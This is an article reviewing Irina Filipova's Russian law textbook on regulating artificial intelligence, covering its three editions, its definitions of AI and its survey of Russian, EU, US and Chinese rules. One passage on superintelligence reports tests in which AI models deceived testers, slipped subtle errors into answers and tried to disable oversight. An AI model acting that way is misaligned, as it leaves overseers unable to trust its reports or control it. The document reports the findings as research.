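# Irina Filipova's textbook "Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" and its editions

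## What is the textbook, how has it grown, and who teaches from it?

*Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (*Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта*) is a textbook for master's students of law by Irina Filipova, an associate professor at Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia. It is a study guide (учебное пособие) in the Russian classification of teaching books, and Filipova wrote it for a single university course of the same name. It has had three editions, in 2020, 2022 and 2025. It covers how states and international bodies regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), and how existing branches of law, from criminal law to labour law, deal with machines that act with some independence.

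The subject was young in Russia when the first edition came out. The president had approved the National Strategy, the country's plan for AI development to 2030, in October 2019, and Lobachevsky University added the course to its master's programme in 2020. In her introduction, Filipova argues that such a course is needed because experts disagree about which activities the law should regulate, countries have chosen very different approaches, and governments can hardly agree on common rules before someone has worked out what the rules are for. She cites a foreign example, an interactive course on regulating AI that Stanford University has offered since 2018. Because so much remains open, the lectures combine settled points with scholars' competing views.

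### The author

Filipova holds the degree of Candidate of Legal Sciences, roughly a doctorate, and specialises in labour law. She works in the Department of Labour Law and Environmental Law at Lobachevsky, the affiliation she gives in *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence: A European Approach to Regulation* (2023). She was writing about AI before the course existed. In 2018 the Russian journal *State and Law* published her article on the legal regulation of AI, which covered Russian rules along with foreign research and practice. She published a short book on AI and labour law in 2019 and another in 2021 on how digital technologies affect work. In *New studies on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence and labor digitalization* (2025), Ildar Begishev and Kirill Tomashevski describe the 2021 book as the first Russian monograph to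 summarise research on that question.

Her later articles cover a wider range of topics. In one, she and V. D. Koroteev consider whether AI will remain an object of law or become a subject of it. Another discusses cyborgs and genetically enhanced people. Filipova also heads a Central Asian research centre on AI regulation at Samarkand State University in Uzbekistan, a connection relevant to the book's translations.

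### What the third edition contains

The third edition has 321 pages, of which 197 are lectures on seven topics. Seminar plans with reading lists take up the next 18 pages, and practical work takes up the 73 after that. Most of the practical work consists of closed tests, in which the student picks from given answers; the rest is open tests, tables and additional tasks. A few pages of examination questions and suggested research topics follow, and then a 22-page bibliography. Filipova intends the research topics for anything from a conference talk to a final thesis.

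Filipova explains the order of the lectures by analogy with a law degree. Law students learn the theory and history of the state and of law before studying particular branches, which make little sense without that grounding. In the same way, her first two topics introduce the technology. The first covers what AI is and how people build it, and the second covers its history, present state and prospects. The third topic is regulation in general, including ethical and technical norms as well as legal ones. The fourth is international law, both global and regional, and the fifth is the law of individual countries. The last two topics cover the branches of law, first public law (such as criminal and administrative law) and then private law (mainly civil law).

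Lawyers may need some patience with this plan. The two lectures on technology take up 43 pages, more than a fifth of the lecture course. In the first, Filipova discusses the Latin root of the word "intellect", IQ testing, Gestalt psychology and the evolution of the brain from worms to the higher mammals before she reaches machines. Some detour is justifiable, since lawyers need to know what counts as AI to say what a rule on AI covers, but it is less clear that master's students need the material on brain evolution. The longest lecture by a clear margin, at 46 pages, is the comparative one on individual countries.

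The law faculty's website holds two files of this edition with different front matter. In one, the faculty's Academic Council recommends the text to students, and the reviewers are M. V. Bundin and Yu. S. Kharitonova, who heads a centre for legal research on AI at Moscow State University. In the other, the faculty's methodological commission recommends it, and Kharitonova is the sole reviewer. The front matter doesn't explain the change, so a citation of the book's official approval is ambiguous unless it identifies the file. The contents list and introduction are the same in both, down to the page numbers, so a page reference to one should work for the other.

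### From 90 pages to 321

Filipova describes the second edition as almost three times as long as the first. The reading list in a 2026 Dagestan State Technical University syllabus, *Legal Regulation of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, gives 90 pages for the first edition and 321 for the third. It also includes a 275-page version dated 2021. Filipova mentions no edition from that year, but 275 pages is about three times 90, so this is probably the second edition under an earlier date. If so, the second edition added 185 pages and the third added only 46.

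Filipova wrote a third edition because the law had changed and the course had kept adding material. The text describes the law as it stood at the start of 2025. Between the two editions, Russia amended the National Strategy in February 2024, and the European Union adopted its regulation on AI, parts of which took effect in August 2024.

No text of the first edition with its title page is at hand for comparison, but there is a good substitute. The website of Dagestan State Technical University, in Makhachkala, carries a lecture course under the heading *Курс лекций «Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта»* (the DSTU file, for short). The file begins at page 3 and has no author's name at its head. Several things point to Filipova's first edition all the same:

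- The introduction addresses master's students of law at Lobachevsky University, a different institution from the one that hosts the file, and calls their course new.
- A footnote to the Stanford course gives 20 April 2020 as the date of access.
- The seven topics come in the same order as in the third edition, and three of them have identical titles.
- The bibliography starts on page 84, which suits a book of 90 pages.

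The wording is stronger evidence than any of these. Whole paragraphs of the file's introduction reappear in the 2025 text with light edits, including the passage on Stanford, whose access date is now 10 December 2024. A sentence that tied AI to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is gone. A common author is by far the simplest explanation, but showing that the file reproduces the 2020 book in full would require comparing it with a library copy. The terms on which the Dagestan university reuses the text are unknown.

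A comparison using the DSTU file in place of the first edition shows where the lectures grew. The page counts below run from the start of one topic to the start of the next and are approximate, since page size and type may differ.

| Lecture topic | Pages in the DSTU file | Pages in the third edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What AI is | 8 | 23 |
| 2. History, present state and prospects of AI | 9 | 20 |
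| 3. Regulation in general | 9 | 30 |
| 4. International law | 9 | 17 |
| 5. Individual countries | 14 | 46 |
| 6. Public law | 10 | 36 |
| 7. Private law | 11 | 25 |
| All lectures | 70 | 197 |

The textbook's coverage of regulation in general, individual countries and public law has more than tripled in each case, while its coverage of international law has not quite doubled. This is roughly what one would expect of a book that follows legislation, because states had produced far more material by 2025 than in 2020.

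The third edition is 231 pages longer than the first. Lectures account for a little over half of the added pages and exercises for almost a third, though not all of the exercises are new to the course. In 2020 Filipova kept the tests and problems in the university's e-learning system and advised students to work through the book and the electronic course together. The third edition includes a section of exercises, so a teacher elsewhere can run the course from the book alone.

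The opening lecture changed in content as well as length. In the DSTU file, it relies on the vocabulary of Russian economic policy. It presents AI as one of a federal programme's "cross-cutting" technologies, meaning those that spread through many industries at once, and lists uses in power generation, farming, transport, trade, banking, medicine, schools and defence. By 2025, the lecture began with the psychology of intelligence and a list of the features of an AI system, and Filipova had changed her definition of AI. A student who mistakes the DSTU file for the current textbook will therefore get an older account of the technology and a survey of the law from four years before the EU regulation.

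### Who teaches from it

The textbook is used in the master's programme of the Lobachevsky law faculty, where the course has run since 2020. The course reached its largest known audience through an online version, which the university opened to the public in March 2021 and which five cohorts took in three years. By Filipova's count, about 2,700 people took it between 2021 and 2023, and more than 1,250 of them passed the tests and received certificates. They came from Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan, among other countries. Filipova does not say how many of these learners opened the book.

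Samarkand State University's press has also published the second and third editions in Uzbek. Most Russian study guides don't get two translations, but these are weak evidence of independent demand because Filipova runs a research centre at the university that published them.

Other Russian universities have started similar courses. Filipova names the Higher School of Economics, Moscow State University and Kazan Federal University, and she expects every law school in the country to have one within a few years. Begishev and Tomashevski add their own institution, Kazan Innovative University, which started its course in 2022. These courses show that there is a market for a textbook, but not whether those universities chose hers.

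The textbook is on the reading list for a course at Dagestan State Technical University, although the students are not lawyers. They are second-year master's students of information security who specialise in cyber intelligence and in countering threats with the help of AI. The course takes 72 hours, 34 of them in class. The third edition is the longest of the four titles under main reading; the other three run from 110 to 236 pages. The 2020 edition and the 275-page version appear under additional reading.

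The listing does not prove that the university uses Filipova's book, because the syllabus requires the library to choose at least one of the listed works as its main text, and that could be a different one. The course also follows a different plan from hers. It begins with the digital economy and information law, then spends most of its time on intellectual property, including copyright and the registration of computer programs. AI comes up mainly in the exercises. In one, students work out who was responsible for an incident with an AI system and which rules were broken. In another, they draft the legal requirements for a bank's anomaly detector. A teacher could use Filipova's lectures for such tasks but could hardly follow them from beginning to end. The rector signed the syllabus in February 2026, and the newest edition it lists is the third.

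### The 2025 review

Begishev and Tomashevski published the fullest assessment of the book in a Kazan University journal, in the same year as the third edition. Their article covers three books, two of them by Filipova. They rank her among the best-known legal scholars in her field, in Russia and abroad, and praise the textbook's theoretical and methodological level and its reach across disciplines. They also like the short summaries at the end of each lecture, which help students organise what they have learned. They think the book will also be useful to teachers, doctoral students and practising researchers.

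The reviewers' independence is open to question. The article includes a declaration of no conflict of interest, yet the first item in its bibliography is a 2024 piece that Begishev wrote with Filipova and four other people. Legal research on AI in Russia is a small field, and reviewers who have never worked with the author may be hard to find. The joint article is a reason to discount the praise, though it isn't improper, particularly because parts of the review are thin. The paragraphs on the public law lecture are mostly general remarks on why the law must keep up with technology, with little about what Filipova wrote. The criticisms deserve more trust, since a colleague has little to gain by inventing them.

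Most of these criticisms concern gaps. Begishev and Tomashevski find Filipova unclear on the place of AI rules in the legal system, the principles that should underlie them, and liability for what robots do. They also object to the book's structure. Filipova covers public law in one lecture and private law in the next, but the reviewers doubt that the two can be separated so sharply, because many branches of law, including labour, business and social security law, draw on both.

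Labour law shows the difficulty of separating private from public law. An employment contract is an agreement between two private parties, but the state limits what they may agree to and penalises employers who break the rules. If a company lets software assign shifts and choose people for dismissal, a worker may have a claim under the contract, and a labour inspector may have a case against the company. The textbook seems to place labour law on the private side, since the reviewers found the EU directive on platform work (work obtained through apps and websites) in the seventh lecture.

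According to the same review, Filipova's 2021 monograph examines digital technology and work through both private and public law. The textbook's split between the two therefore looks like a convenient way to teach a dozen branches of law in two lectures, and it does little harm as long as students don't treat it as a theory. A teacher with a class of labour lawyers would do well to assign the sixth and seventh lectures together.

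## How does the textbook define artificial intelligence?

Filipova changed her definition between the first and third editions. In 2020, according to the DSTU file, she defined AI as the ability of intelligent systems to perform creative functions that usually belong to humans. In 2025, she defines it as an artificially created system that shows learning, autonomy, creativity and rationality in its decisions, can act in virtual space and can affect the physical world.

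Filipova treats the definition of AI as unsettled because computer scientists have not agreed on one. She follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote one of the best-known textbooks on AI, in sorting definitions into four groups: systems that think like people, act like people, think rationally or act rationally. Her own definition draws on more than one group.

### From an ability to a system

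The newer wording is easier to build law on. A system has a maker and usually an owner. A regulator can test it or order it off the market, and a court can ask who was running it when it hurt someone. None of this applies to an ability. Much of the EU's AI Act depends on there being an identifiable system. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and a "recall" means getting a system back from deployers or disabling it.

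The change is smaller than it looks, though, because both versions list the same parts: a knowledge base, a problem solver and an interface for communicating with people. In the earlier DSTU file, Filipova described these as parts of machines that possess AI, while the third edition calls the machine itself AI.

Filipova's 2024 article contains an intermediate version of the definition. It already calls AI a system, but includes only rationality, creativity and autonomy. Her explanation of the definition mentions learning as a basis for creativity. The textbook makes learning a separate requirement, which causes problems in her examples.

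### Six features and four senses

Filipova lists six features that she says characterise any AI system:

1. It can learn, in the sense of receiving new knowledge from outside.
2. It has at least some autonomy, so it can act without human intervention.
3. It is creative and can produce something that did not exist before.
4. It is rational and can choose the best of the possible solutions.
5. It includes software, which people or other AI systems have made.
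6. It can act in the virtual world as well as the physical one.

The last two criteria do little to distinguish AI from other software, so the distinction depends mostly on the first four. Creativity is the hardest of these to apply because Filipova doesn't say how new a result must be. Even a route planner may suggest a route that nobody has driven.

Filipova also gives three features that distinguish AI from an ordinary information system, citing the European Law Institute. Developers used a huge amount of data or specialised knowledge to build it, it can create know-how as it works, and its results are to some degree formally uncertain. These features are also matters of degree, but a lawyer could at least ask an engineer about them.

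Filipova separates four senses of the term "AI": a system, a model, a technology, and a field of science and engineering. In a chatbot, for example, the service that a customer uses is a system, and the trained network inside it is a model. Language processing is one of the technologies behind it, and the research that produced them belongs to the field.

Filipova notes that until 2024 people often used "model" and "system" interchangeably. EU lawmakers then separated the two in the AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" and "general-purpose AI system" separately, but it doesn't define "AI model" alone. The distinction matters when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it. Filipova's summary at the end of the lecture lists only three senses and omits the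 model, so students who revise from the summary alone will miss it.

### Comparison with Russian and EU law

Law 123-FZ, the 2020 statute on the Moscow experiment, defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and match the results of human intellectual work. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The table compares both definitions with the textbook's.

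| Element | Filipova, 2025 | Law 123-FZ | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An artificially created system | A complex of technological solutions, including infrastructure, software, processes and services | A machine-based system |
| Learning | Required | Self-learning is among the functions imitated | Optional after deployment |
| Autonomy | Required to some degree | Implied by finding solutions without a preset algorithm | Required, at varying levels |
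| Creativity | Required | Absent | Absent, though outputs may include content |
| Rationality | Required | Absent | Absent, though the system has explicit or implicit objectives |
| Inference from input | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Human yardstick | Absent | Results at least comparable with human intellectual work | Absent |
| Effects | Can act in virtual space and affect the physical world | Absent | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments |

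The textbook's definition is narrower than the EU's. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system can count as AI even if it doesn't learn after deployment. They give the example of a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. It is unclear whether a filter that stops learning once installed would meet Filipova's definition, because she doesn't say whether training before release is enough, and it is hard to see what a spam filter creates. A lawyer who used her definition to decide whether the EU Act covers a client's product could wrongly conclude that it does not.

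Filipova's definition also leaves out the capacity to infer, which the European Commission treats as essential. That capacity separates AI from software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a database query for last month's customers.

The Russian definition has a different weakness, because it measures AI against humans. In *The norm-definition of artificial intelligence* (2024), Evgeniy Kovanov, a postgraduate at Vladimir State University, asks how that comparison could apply to work that people can't do, such as interpreting sensor data beyond human perception. In her 2024 article, Filipova called the Russian definition hardly optimal and the one in the EU's draft fairly successful. In the textbook, she explains the Russian wording without criticising it, tracing it to "software and hardware complex", a term that was common in Russian work on AI and that she treats as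 equivalent to "AI system".

From this Filipova concludes that legal definitions treat AI as a system rather than a technology or a field of research. The EU Act fits this conclusion, as does the United States Code, which, according to Kovanov, also describes a machine-based system. The Russian statute fits poorly because its "complex of technological solutions" includes communications infrastructure and data services that many systems might share. Elsewhere in the same lecture, Filipova uses that phrase to explain AI as a technology.

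Russian state standards also count against her claim. Kovanov cites a 2020 standard on trust in AI systems that nearly repeats the statute's wording but defines AI as the "ability of a technical system". A 1990 Soviet standard, which he says is still in force, defines AI as a computer's ability to model thinking. Kovanov counts both among the acts that matter legally, although technical standards are not laws. Filipova herself takes a classification of AI systems from a companion to the 2020 standard, approved on the same day. Her claim therefore holds for the EU but not for Russia, where official documents have also used her older definition of AI as an ability.

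Filipova also wrongly attributes a definition beginning with "machine-based system" to the EU draft of April 2021. That draft defined AI as software developed with listed techniques. The wording she quotes comes from the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023.

### Forms, kinds and types

The companion standard classifies AI systems by eight criteria, including their degree of autonomy and their methods of processing information. Filipova summarises it and then uses three simpler divisions to avoid overloading law students with technical detail.

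The textbook divides AI by form into virtual and cyber-physical. A voice assistant is virtual, while a self-driving car is cyber-physical because the AI has a body. Filipova admits that the distinction is not strict, since every program needs hardware and every robot needs software. She rejects the view that only a robot could become fully intelligent, because a virtual system can act through machines that belong to someone else.

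Filipova divides automatic robots into generations. The first follows a fixed program, and the second still does repetitive tasks but can adjust to different conditions. Only the third can handle a growing range of tasks, some of them creative, and she finds elements of AI only in this generation. This follows from her requirement of creativity, but it would not be a safe guide to EU law, because the European Commission gives a robot arm that learns by trial and error to grasp objects as an example of AI, even if the grasping is repetitive.

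Filipova divides AI into narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI handles one task or a fairly small group of tasks, general AI matches human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence exceeds the intelligence of an individual or of all humanity. She also describes a four-step scale on which systems react to a situation, use limited memory, recognise thoughts and emotions, or are aware of themselves. The first two steps are narrow AI. In the DSTU file she called the steps "types", a word she now uses for something else.

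The third edition divides AI into moderating, predictive and generative types. Moderating AI finds and removes unwanted content, predictive AI forecasts things such as the outcome of a lawsuit, and generative AI produces new text, images or music. These types describe what people use a system for, although Filipova says they show how it reaches a decision. For example, the same language model can screen comments and draft a contract.

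### Is Deep Blue AI?

Filipova lists learning first among the features that any AI system has, but her example of the simplest narrow AI does not meet this definition as she describes it. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. She says that such a system reacts to the situation in front of it, forms no memory and does not draw on past experience.

If the grandmaster games that engineers loaded into the machine counted as new knowledge from outside, the example would hold, but any database would also learn whenever someone added a record. Filipova also says that learning combined with autonomy amounts to self-learning, which is more than being loaded with data.

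Filipova also incorrectly writes in both editions that Deep Blue could not evaluate possible future moves. In the third, she adds that it searched a tree of chess moves, which means examining future moves.

EU law might exclude Deep Blue for a different reason. The European Commission's guidelines class chess programs that use minimax as classical heuristics, which fall outside the definition, because they apply predefined rules and do not need to learn from data. Minimax searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play well. Deep Blue worked broadly in this way. However, the guidelines also list search methods among the techniques that can make a system AI. Under Law 123-FZ, Deep Blue easily meets the requirement of results comparable to a human's, but it lacks the self-learning that the law also mentions.

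The same difficulty affects expert systems, which apply "if, then" rules and matter more to lawyers. Filipova includes them among the products of AI research, but a medical program that applies doctors' rules would not meet her definition if it never learns from its patients. The Commission, by contrast, names early medical expert systems as AI. The simplest fix would be to make learning optional, as the EU did.

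### General AI and superintelligence

Filipova describes general AI by what it can do, but adds that it will have consciousness. This makes the category much harder to use, because a machine could match people at every intellectual task and it would still be unclear whether it was conscious. She also writes that generative models show "sparks of consciousness", but the title of the 2023 paper she cites refers to sparks of artificial general intelligence, not consciousness. As a sign of progress, she describes a single AI system that found new relationships in the mathematics of knots and then predicted how proteins fold. Google DeepMind did both, but with different systems.

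Filipova writes that, as of the end of 2024, general AI did not exist, and AI beat people at tasks such as image classification but lagged behind them in many harder ones. Since then, AI agents have begun to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

In the DSTU file, Filipova covers superintelligence in one sentence, writing that it would surpass human intelligence in every respect and that it attracts interest as a new level of technology, while many researchers fear it as a threat to humanity. In the more detailed third edition, she expects general AI to help create superintelligence, because the smarter a machine becomes, the faster it can increase its own intelligence. Superintelligence might invent treatments, design materials and improve how society is run, but it would also be a threat because its capabilities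 would exceed those of humanity. She says that researchers are already asking how to program it to be friendly to humans and that nobody has found an answer.

That statement was fair at the end of 2024 and still is. The second lecture adds some evidence for concern, including December 2024 tests by Apollo Research in which AI models introduced subtle errors into their answers and tried to disable oversight. By Filipova's account, most of the models admitted the deception in almost 80% of cases after simple follow-up questions, while OpenAI's o1 did so in only about 20%.

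She also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that superhuman AI, if built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. She cites forecasts for human-level or superhuman AI ranging from Elon Musk's guess of the end of 2025 to Geoffrey Hinton's range of five to twenty years. She presents no researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, so a teacher who wants students to debate the question will need to add opposing views.

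## How does the textbook describe regulation in Russia and abroad?

In the third, fourth and fifth lectures, Filipova writes that most countries regulate AI lightly, the EU regulates it strictly, and more and more governments are considering binding rules for the riskiest systems. She places Russia closer to the United States than to the EU or China. This outline holds up well, but several details were wrong or out of date when the book appeared.

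### From three approaches to nine

In the DSTU file, Filipova described two main approaches to regulating AI. The legalist approach starts from existing law and identifies the problems that robots raise, such as liability, confidentiality and cybersecurity. The technological approach starts from the machines, such as drones, robot assistants and exoskeletons, and addresses the law afterwards. Her example was Syntec Numérique, a French industry association of 1,800 companies. It argued that AI needed no legal framework of its own, and that a general law would make little sense because the technologies differ so much between fields such as transport and medicine.

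Filipova added a combined approach because many researchers had not reached firm conclusions. It separates the ethics of using robots from robotics as engineering and applies the law only to the first, but a safety rule for a factory robot concerns both its use and its engineering. It is also hard to see how this approach combines the other two.

To show the harm that heavy rules can do, Filipova took an example from Nicolas Petit, a law professor at the University of Liège. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited motor vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Filipova says the Act destroyed the country's young car industry and let France and Germany overtake it. The third edition repeats the story without crediting Petit. But the motor vehicles of 1865 were heavy steam engines, and Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886,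 so Britain hardly had a car industry to destroy, though the Act may well have discouraged later inventors.

The third edition drops the three approaches. Filipova now places regulation on a scale from soft to hard, using nine approaches from a consultation paper that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published in August 2024. From softest to strictest, governments can:

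1. state general principles;
2. leave the detail to technical standards;
3. experiment, for example with regulatory sandboxes;
4. help developers to build responsible systems;
5. amend existing laws;
6. require openness about AI systems;
7. set duties according to risk;
8. set duties that protect human rights;
9. impose liability and penalties for misuse.

A country can use several of these at once. The list is more useful to a law student than the 2020 scheme because each item is something a government can do. The order is only approximate, since Russia's sandboxes, for example, rest on a federal law.

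Filipova then reduces the nine approaches to three models. In the soft model, the state publishes strategies and industry largely regulates itself. In the hard model, the state relies mainly on binding law. The hybrid model mixes the two. Her examples are the United States, the EU and China.

The hybrid model is confusing because Filipova defines it first as a mix of voluntary and binding rules and then as regulation sector by sector. By the second definition Russia would also be hybrid, since she calls its regulation segmented, yet she classes it as soft. Students would do better to consider separately how binding each country's rules are and how much they cover. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, cover a narrow field, but companies must obey them.

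### Risks, ethics and technical standards

Filipova treats risk as the reason to regulate AI. She groups the risks under seven headings, based on an MIT-hosted database of more than 700 risks. They range from inequality and disinformation to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

One of Filipova's examples is a recruiting program that Amazon commissioned in 2014. The program learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and in 2015 its developers noticed that it chose women far less often. Amazon corrected it but could not rule out that it would discriminate in some other way, and abandoned it by early 2017. Filipova concludes that the main tasks of regulation are protecting human rights, ensuring safety and preventing abuse.

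Filipova's account of ethical rules begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. They forbid a robot to harm humans, then require it to obey humans and to protect itself. In both editions, she writes that these laws later gained universal recognition and became the basis for the development of robotics. In 2020 she called them unspoken norms for robot makers, and in 2025 she extended this to the makers of AI systems in general.

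Asimov's laws are not the foundation of the robotics industry. In the DSTU file, Filipova lists combat robots among the military uses of AI, and Asimov's first law would rule them out. She also lists robot standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which set safety requirements for the people who design and install machines, whereas Asimov's laws are commands that a machine would have to interpret. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics mentions the laws but treats them as addressed to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can turn them into machine code. A teacher can still use the laws to start a discussion.

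In both editions, Filipova cites the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, as an example of real ethical rules. The third edition adds the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and the code of ethics drawn up in 2021 by Russia's AI Alliance, a group of companies including Sber and Yandex. She is sceptical of such codes because breaking one has no legal consequences, and because large developers promote, and sometimes pay for, the argument that ethics is enough. She repeats the criticism in her section on Russia, where she writes that the codes reflect companies' wish to delay laws that would restrict them.

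Technical standards set testable requirements. In April 2020, ISO's committee on AI had 30 full members and 14 observers; by the textbook's third edition, it had more than 40 members and 25 observers. Some of this work reaches Russian law through national standards. The DSTU file lists standard 24668, on managing big data analysis, as still in development. ISO published it in 2022, and Russia adopted an identical national standard dated the same year.

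### International rules

In 2020, Filipova had few international documents on AI to describe. Apart from the Asilomar principles and ISO's standards, the main ones were the May 2019 AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a June 2019 G20 statement that endorsed the OECD's principles. Russia is not in the OECD, but it accepted the principles as a member of the G20. All of these documents were soft law, and there was no UN treaty on AI.

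The third edition reports much more soft law but still no general UN treaty. UNESCO was only preparing to draft ethical norms in 2020, but it adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first two general resolutions on AI. The United States proposed the one on safe AI for sustainable development, and China proposed the one on helping countries build their AI capacity.

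In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Filipova rightly warns that the convention requires little. States have wide discretion in how they implement it and how far they apply it to private companies, and it does not cover national security, defence or scientific research. She does not mention that Russia left the Council in 2022, which a Russian student needs to know to understand why the convention is not part of Russian law.

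The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which links Russia with other former Soviet republics, matters more to her readers. Its Interparliamentary Assembly adopted recommendations on AI in 2023 and approved a draft model law in April 2024. A model law is a template for national parliaments and is not binding by itself. The draft emphasises risk assessment and would let states restrict high-risk uses.

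Filipova misreports how the UN adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. She writes that 143 states voted for it and seven, including Russia, voted against it. The General Assembly adopted the Pact by consensus, and the vote she cites was on setting aside a Russian amendment about interference in states' domestic affairs.

She also expected a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 120 states supported one, and the UN Secretary-General wanted it by 2026. In November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed only to start developing rules and did not decide whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

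### Russia

The Russian part of the DSTU file is short because there was little law to describe. Filipova covered the National Strategy, five technical standards and Law 123-FZ, which was one day old when she added it. The law set up a five-year special regime in Moscow to make it easier to develop and use AI. A bill on experimental legal regimes for the whole country was still before parliament.

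That bill became Law 258-FZ in July 2020. It allows companies to test promising technologies that existing law does not adequately cover, and the Ministry of Economic Development keeps a public register of the experiments. In August 2020 the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. The concept based regulation on encouraging the technology and reserved restrictions for uses with an objectively high risk of harm.

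Two laws from 2023 regulate particular uses of AI. One provides a legal basis for crewless ships. The other requires the owners of websites and apps to tell users about recommendation algorithms and disclose what data the algorithms use. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block a site until its owner complies.

Filipova concludes that Russia's approach resembles the American one, since both rely on self-regulation and avoid slowing the technology down. The comparison fits Russia's ethics codes and strategies, but not its law on recommendation algorithms. That law lets a regulator block websites, which goes beyond self-regulation, and it resembles a rule that China introduced in 2022.

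Filipova writes that the February 2024 amendments to the National Strategy introduced the principle of technological sovereignty, meaning reliance on domestic technology. However, the principle was already in the 2019 text.

Several changes were pending when she finished the book. The government planned to approve a new concept in 2025, and the draft gave preference to separate rules for each sector over a general AI law. An amended version of Law 123-FZ was due to take effect on 1 September 2025. The digital ministry had also drafted a Digital Code to bring scattered rules together, but a presidential council on civil legislation did not support it. Begishev and Tomashevski, writing later in 2025, describe the code as still in preparation. Anyone teaching from the Russian section now would need to check the current status of all three.

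### The European Union

Filipova gives the EU the fullest treatment of any jurisdiction. She divides its policy into two stages. From 2016 to 2021 the EU produced resolutions, strategies and ethical guidelines, and from 2021 it turned them into binding law, above all the AI Act. In 2020 the European Commission had distinguished only low and high risk. Its draft Act of April 2021 had four levels:

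- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school.
- **High risk.** Systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts must meet strict safety requirements and remain under human control. Providers must assess them before putting them on the market, in some cases with an outside body.
- **Moderate risk.** People must be able to know that they are dealing with AI.
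- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other systems face no special restrictions.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document these models. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider must also test it for dangers and report serious incidents.

This is a good summary of the Act's structure, but some details come from drafts. Filipova writes that the recommendation systems of social networks with more than 45 million users count as high-risk, and that developers must design generative models not to create illegal content. The European Parliament proposed both rules in its 2023 amendments, but neither is in the final Act. She also says providers must assess the conformity of moderate-risk systems, although the Act requires this only for high-risk ones.

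Filipova warns providers of general-purpose models about fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual profit, which could mislead a client. That maximum is for banned practices, and the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, which is usually far larger than profit. For general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Filipova correctly says that these fines become possible in August 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Her dates for high-risk systems need checking against the current text of the Act, because the Commission proposed postponing those rules in November 2025.

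### The United States and China

Filipova calls American regulation a "patchwork quilt". Her account of the early years, including the 2019 presidential order on American leadership in AI, is largely the same as in the DSTU file. The newer material covers voluntary promises seven large companies made in July 2023, such as testing products before release, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Filipova saw this as a possible turn towards stricter rules.

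The states have moved faster than Congress, but only on narrow questions. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI is used in a video interview, and Tennessee protects people's voices from imitation. Filipova attributes the soft federal approach largely to the influence of technology companies, and she expected the new administration to deregulate further in 2025. That forecast has held up. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

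China has regulated AI one technology at a time. After a national plan in 2017 and laws on data in 2021, its internet regulator issued rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. For example, users can turn recommendations off, and providers of synthetic media must label it and register their algorithms. Filipova describes this approach as "flexible", which fits the way China adds and revises rules, though companies that have to register their algorithms may not find the rules lenient.

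She expects a general AI law to open the next stage in China, in 2025 or 2026. The draft she discusses came from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It would require permits for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for everything else, but the list did not yet exist. In November 2026, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* that China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation.

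### How quickly the survey dated

The third edition's account of South Korean law soon went out of date. Filipova calls the country's 2019 strategy "deregulation" because it removed restrictions on much AI research and increased funding. She then describes an AI bill that a parliamentary committee approved in February 2023 and the National Assembly postponed in May 2024. The Assembly passed an AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 16 days after Filipova last consulted her source on the bill, and the Act took effect in January 2026. A student who relies on the third edition will therefore think that South Korea has no general AI law, although it was one of the first countries to pass one.

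Filipova's description of the Korean approach remains more accurate than her report on the bill. She expected a law that would take account of risk, as the EU's does, but would be less strict and more favourable to innovation. The Act fits that description because it concentrates on high-impact and generative AI and its fines are small.

Other entries also changed within months:

| Jurisdiction | Position in the third edition | Later development |
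|---|---|---|
| Canada | An AI bill is before a parliamentary committee | The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |
| Japan | The government sees no need to hurry with an AI law | Parliament passed a law promoting AI in May 2025 |
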